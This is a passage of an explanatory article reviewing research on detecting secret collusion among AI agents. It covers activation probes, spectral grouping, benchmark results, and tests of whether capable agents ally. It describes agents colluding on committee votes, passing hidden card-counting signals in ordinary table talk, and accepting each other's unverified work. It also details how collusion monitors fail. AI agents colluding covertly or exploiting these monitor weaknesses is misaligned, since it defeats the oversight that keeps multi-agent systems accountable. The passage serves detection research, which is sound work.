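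The paper's own test with four parties had one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, read short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. The model's internal state at each name stood in for an agent. When the texts described two teams, the method found them in all five repetitions. When everyone was on one team, it produced the same split in one of five. The ratios were 1.09 and 1.00 respectively, so the signal was consistent but far weaker than in the example above. When the team names contradicted the description of who worked with whom, the split followed the names, so a label alone can produce an apparent coalition.

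Berg and colleagues also trained 12 small networks to coordinate in three groups of four. The method separated the groups cleanly in four of five runs. When two networks changed groups partway through training, it detected the change in all five runs, even though rewards soon returned to their old level.

A check for false alarms used another 12 networks, each trained separately to imitate one of three fixed rules. Networks with the same rule behaved almost identically, and standard clustering of their actions found three groups. The spectral method found none, with a ratio of 1.01.

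That check is weaker than it looks because the researchers fed each network its own random inputs while recording its internal state. Networks that receive unrelated inputs and never communicate must have unrelated states, however they were trained. When all 12 received the same inputs, the three groups reappeared. In the coordination experiment, members of a group received the same target as part of their input, which could explain much of the method's success there. So it isn't clear that the method can distinguish a coalition from agents that have merely seen the same thing, such as the messages in a group chat. Berg and colleagues recommend it for picking out groups that deserve a closer look, not as proof of collusion or intent.

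### Reading several agents at once

Researchers at Oxford use examples of collusion to learn what to look for. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, they train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and scores how much it resembles a colluder. They then combine the scores of the whole group. One of their five methods puts four agents in order of their scores, from s₁ down to s₄, and computes

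S = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2

Scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0 give 1.9, while scores of 2.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 give only 1.1, because the second set has one high-scoring agent instead of two. Other methods use the highest score, the spread of the scores or the full activations.

The team trained the probes on 50 scenarios from its benchmark, NARCBench. In each scenario, a committee of four votes on a decision, and in half the runs two members have secret instructions to push through the worse option. The team then tested the probes on six unfamiliar kinds of task, such as code review and stock manipulation, and on blackjack games in which one agent counts cards and tells its partner when to bet high, using a code hidden in ordinary table talk.

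The measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the worst and best of the five methods for each model.

| Model | Unfamiliar tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
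| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The best figures overstate how well the approach would work in practice, since an investigator wouldn't know in advance which method to use. For example, comparing the agents' full activations worked best for GPT-OSS in blackjack and worst for DeepSeek. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents, the best result on unfamiliar tasks was 0.64.

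Reading the conversation was no substitute, however. When told to look for suspicious behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every run as collusion, including all the honest ones, according to the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*

A high AUROC can also hide an impractical alarm. On the unfamiliar tasks, the best method caught only 38% of collusion when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of honest runs. Suppose 100 of 100,000 groups are colluding. This detector would catch 38 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real. (With only a few dozen honest runs to test on, the 38% is itself a rough figure.)

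The colluders in NARCBench were following instructions, unlike those in the Hugging Face incident. The Oxford team therefore tested its probes on pairs of agents that had drifted into accepting each other's unverified work, much like Cahyono's pairs. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73.

### What the probes respond to

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, offer an explanation for this drop. In NARCBench every colluder has instructions to collude and no honest agent does, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions but refused. A probe trained as in NARCBench couldn't tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46).

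After refusers were added to the training examples, the new probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it relied mostly on the instructions in the context. When the researchers removed those instructions and ran the probe on the same messages again, its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

A detector can also look accurate only because it is tested after the outcome. Once a committee has voted, a rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.99 without looking inside a model, but it cannot be used before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every collusion attempt before the outcome, including attempts that fail.

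The researchers also gave agents identical instructions and let each decide whether to join. A probe trained on those decisions separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98, so the decision is detectable in the activations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 45% of attempts, and its worst errors involved agents that had coordinated honestly in private. The researchers' reconstruction of a published detector called AcMAS was even worse at distinguishing collusion from ordinary cooperation. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators.

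In a last test, the researchers trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights and gave them no instructions. The probe from the 86% result ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly. But it flagged 21% to 28% of honest groups at the threshold that had produced 1% false alarms before. An operator would have to reset the threshold for each new setting, using honest traffic from that setting.

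### Who has the access

These methods need very different records.

| Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Mutual information between actions | A log of every agent's actions |
| Price test | The sellers' prices and a model of competition |
| Rewording and replacement | The partner's full prompts and a fresh copy of its model |
| Spectral split | Every agent's activations, recorded at the same moments |
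| Probes | Every agent's activations and labelled examples for each model |

A company that runs all the agents can use any of these detection methods, but most are difficult to use when the agents belong to different companies. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a procurement platform where competing firms' agents submit bids. The platform can read the bids and their timing, but it can't look inside the bidders' models. Ghanem proposes a detector that uses only messages, timing and tool calls, but it has not yet been tested with real measurements.

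Probes could work across companies if each developer scored its own agents and shared only the scores. The scores would need a common scale, such as standard deviations above each model's average score on honest runs. Methods that compare full activations are harder to use across companies, because the same position in two models' activations may not mean the same thing.

That problem also limits a method that needs no labelled examples. Molinari and Bettineschi (*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, 2026) translate each agent's activations into words the model is disposed to say, then look for a pair of agents that share words with each other but not with the other agents. The method's AUROC averaged 0.92 on committee tasks, but only 0.52 on tasks where agents had different roles. It also requires all agents to run on the same model, which rules out most mixed populations.

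The other internal methods' false alarm rates in mixed populations are also unknown. In the experiments above, the agents in each group shared one model or network design.

### Testing whether capability decides who joins

Once an investigator has a reliable list of alliances, a permutation test can show whether they are associated with capability. Suppose five developers each supply a strong agent and a weak one, and the log contains 100 alliances between agents from different developers. Each pair of strong agents has allied five times, each mixed pair twice and each pair of weak agents once.

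| Kind of pair | Possible pairs | Alliances |
|---|---|---|
| Strong-strong | 10 | 50 |
| Strong-weak | 20 | 40 |
| Weak-weak | 10 | 10 |

The investigator should label agents "strong" or "weak" before looking at the log, using a test of ability at the task. The observed share of strong-strong alliances is 50%. To see what that share would be if the labels meant nothing, the investigator either keeps or switches each developer's two labels, then recounts. With five developers, there are 32 ways to do this.

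| Developers with switched labels | Number of ways | Strong-strong alliances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true labels) | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 38 |
| 2 | 10 | 28 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 |

The average is 25, and only the true labels give 50. If capability made no difference, a result this extreme would occur one time in 32, or about 3%.

Shuffling the capability labels within each developer's models keeps a developer's popularity from being mistaken for an effect of capability. If agents like Claude models but don't care which one they get, switching the labels of the two Claude models should make no systematic difference. Shuffling labels across developers would not separate the two effects. However, shuffling within developers allows fewer possible arrangements. Three developers with one strong and one weak agent each allow only eight, so the p-value could not fall below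 12.5% even if the pattern were perfect. Two strong and two weak agents from each developer would allow 216.

A low probability still doesn't prove that strong agents prefer each other. In the example, each strong agent has 28 alliances and each weak one has 12. If the investigator keeps those totals and matches partners at random, the expected counts are about 49 strong-strong, 42 mixed and 9 weak-weak, almost exactly the counts in the log. Strong agents may ally more often, or all agents may prefer them as partners. A log with 60 strong-strong, 20 mixed and 20 weak-weak alliances would have the same totals per agent, but would be much better evidence that strong agents prefer each other.

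Similar training could produce even that pattern, since accurate models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. To check, the investigator can measure how often the two models in each pair make the same mistakes when working separately, then compare pairs that are equally similar but differ in strength. If pairs of strong models ally no more often than other equally similar pairs, similarity explains the alliances better than capability does.

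### Experiments that isolate the cause

The easiest explanation to test is that strong agents choose each other because of their names. A test could have a strong agent choose between a strong and a weak candidate from the same developer, after several rounds in which it can see how both perform. The choice would then be repeated with the names switched and with no names.

| What drives the choice | True names | Switched names | No names |
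|---|---|---|---|
| The name | Strong candidate | Weak candidate | No preference |
| Performance | Strong candidate | Strong candidate | Strong candidate |

Using one developer's models also removes most of the clues in writing style, because even the best models in Desai and colleagues' tests rarely identified the exact model behind a text. If an agent shows a preference when names are hidden, but only after it has seen results, performance is the likely cause. If the preference is there from the first round, something in the messages is revealing the candidates' identities, and the experimenter can have a separate model rewrite all the messages in one style.

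Replacing a partner tests whether an existing alliance depends on that partner's strength. The experimenter removes one strong partner and substitutes a weak agent with the same name, instructions and history. A second version uses a strong newcomer, because any change of partner can disturb an alliance, as it did for some of Cahyono's pairs. Suppose 80% of alliances survive without a replacement, 60% survive a strong newcomer and 20% survive a weak one. Then 20 points of the drop come from changing partners and 40 from the loss of capability. The experimenter measures whether the remaining partner stays in the alliance. Outsiders' losses are a poor measure because a weak agent would probably take less from them even if the alliance survived.

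The experimenter should also run the two original strong agents with no contact between them. If the weak agents lose just as much, each strong agent was exploiting them on its own.

The last thing to vary is how much outsiders lose when others form an alliance. Suppose four traders earn 10 points each, and any two who ally earn 14 each. The other two still earn 10 in one version, 7 in another, and 4 in a third. If alliances are equally common in all three, the agents are pursuing their own gain and ignoring the effect on others. If alliances become rarer as the losses grow, the harm to outsiders deters the agents. If alliances become more common, the agents are partly motivated by getting ahead of the others.

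Running the same three versions with strong outsiders would come closest to testing the original worry. If a pair is willing to impose a 6-point loss on weak outsiders but not on strong ones, its behavior can't be explained only by the choice of a useful partner. The pair may be sparing outsiders because they are strong, or it may expect strong outsiders to retaliate. Repeating the test with outsiders who cannot respond would distinguish between these explanations.
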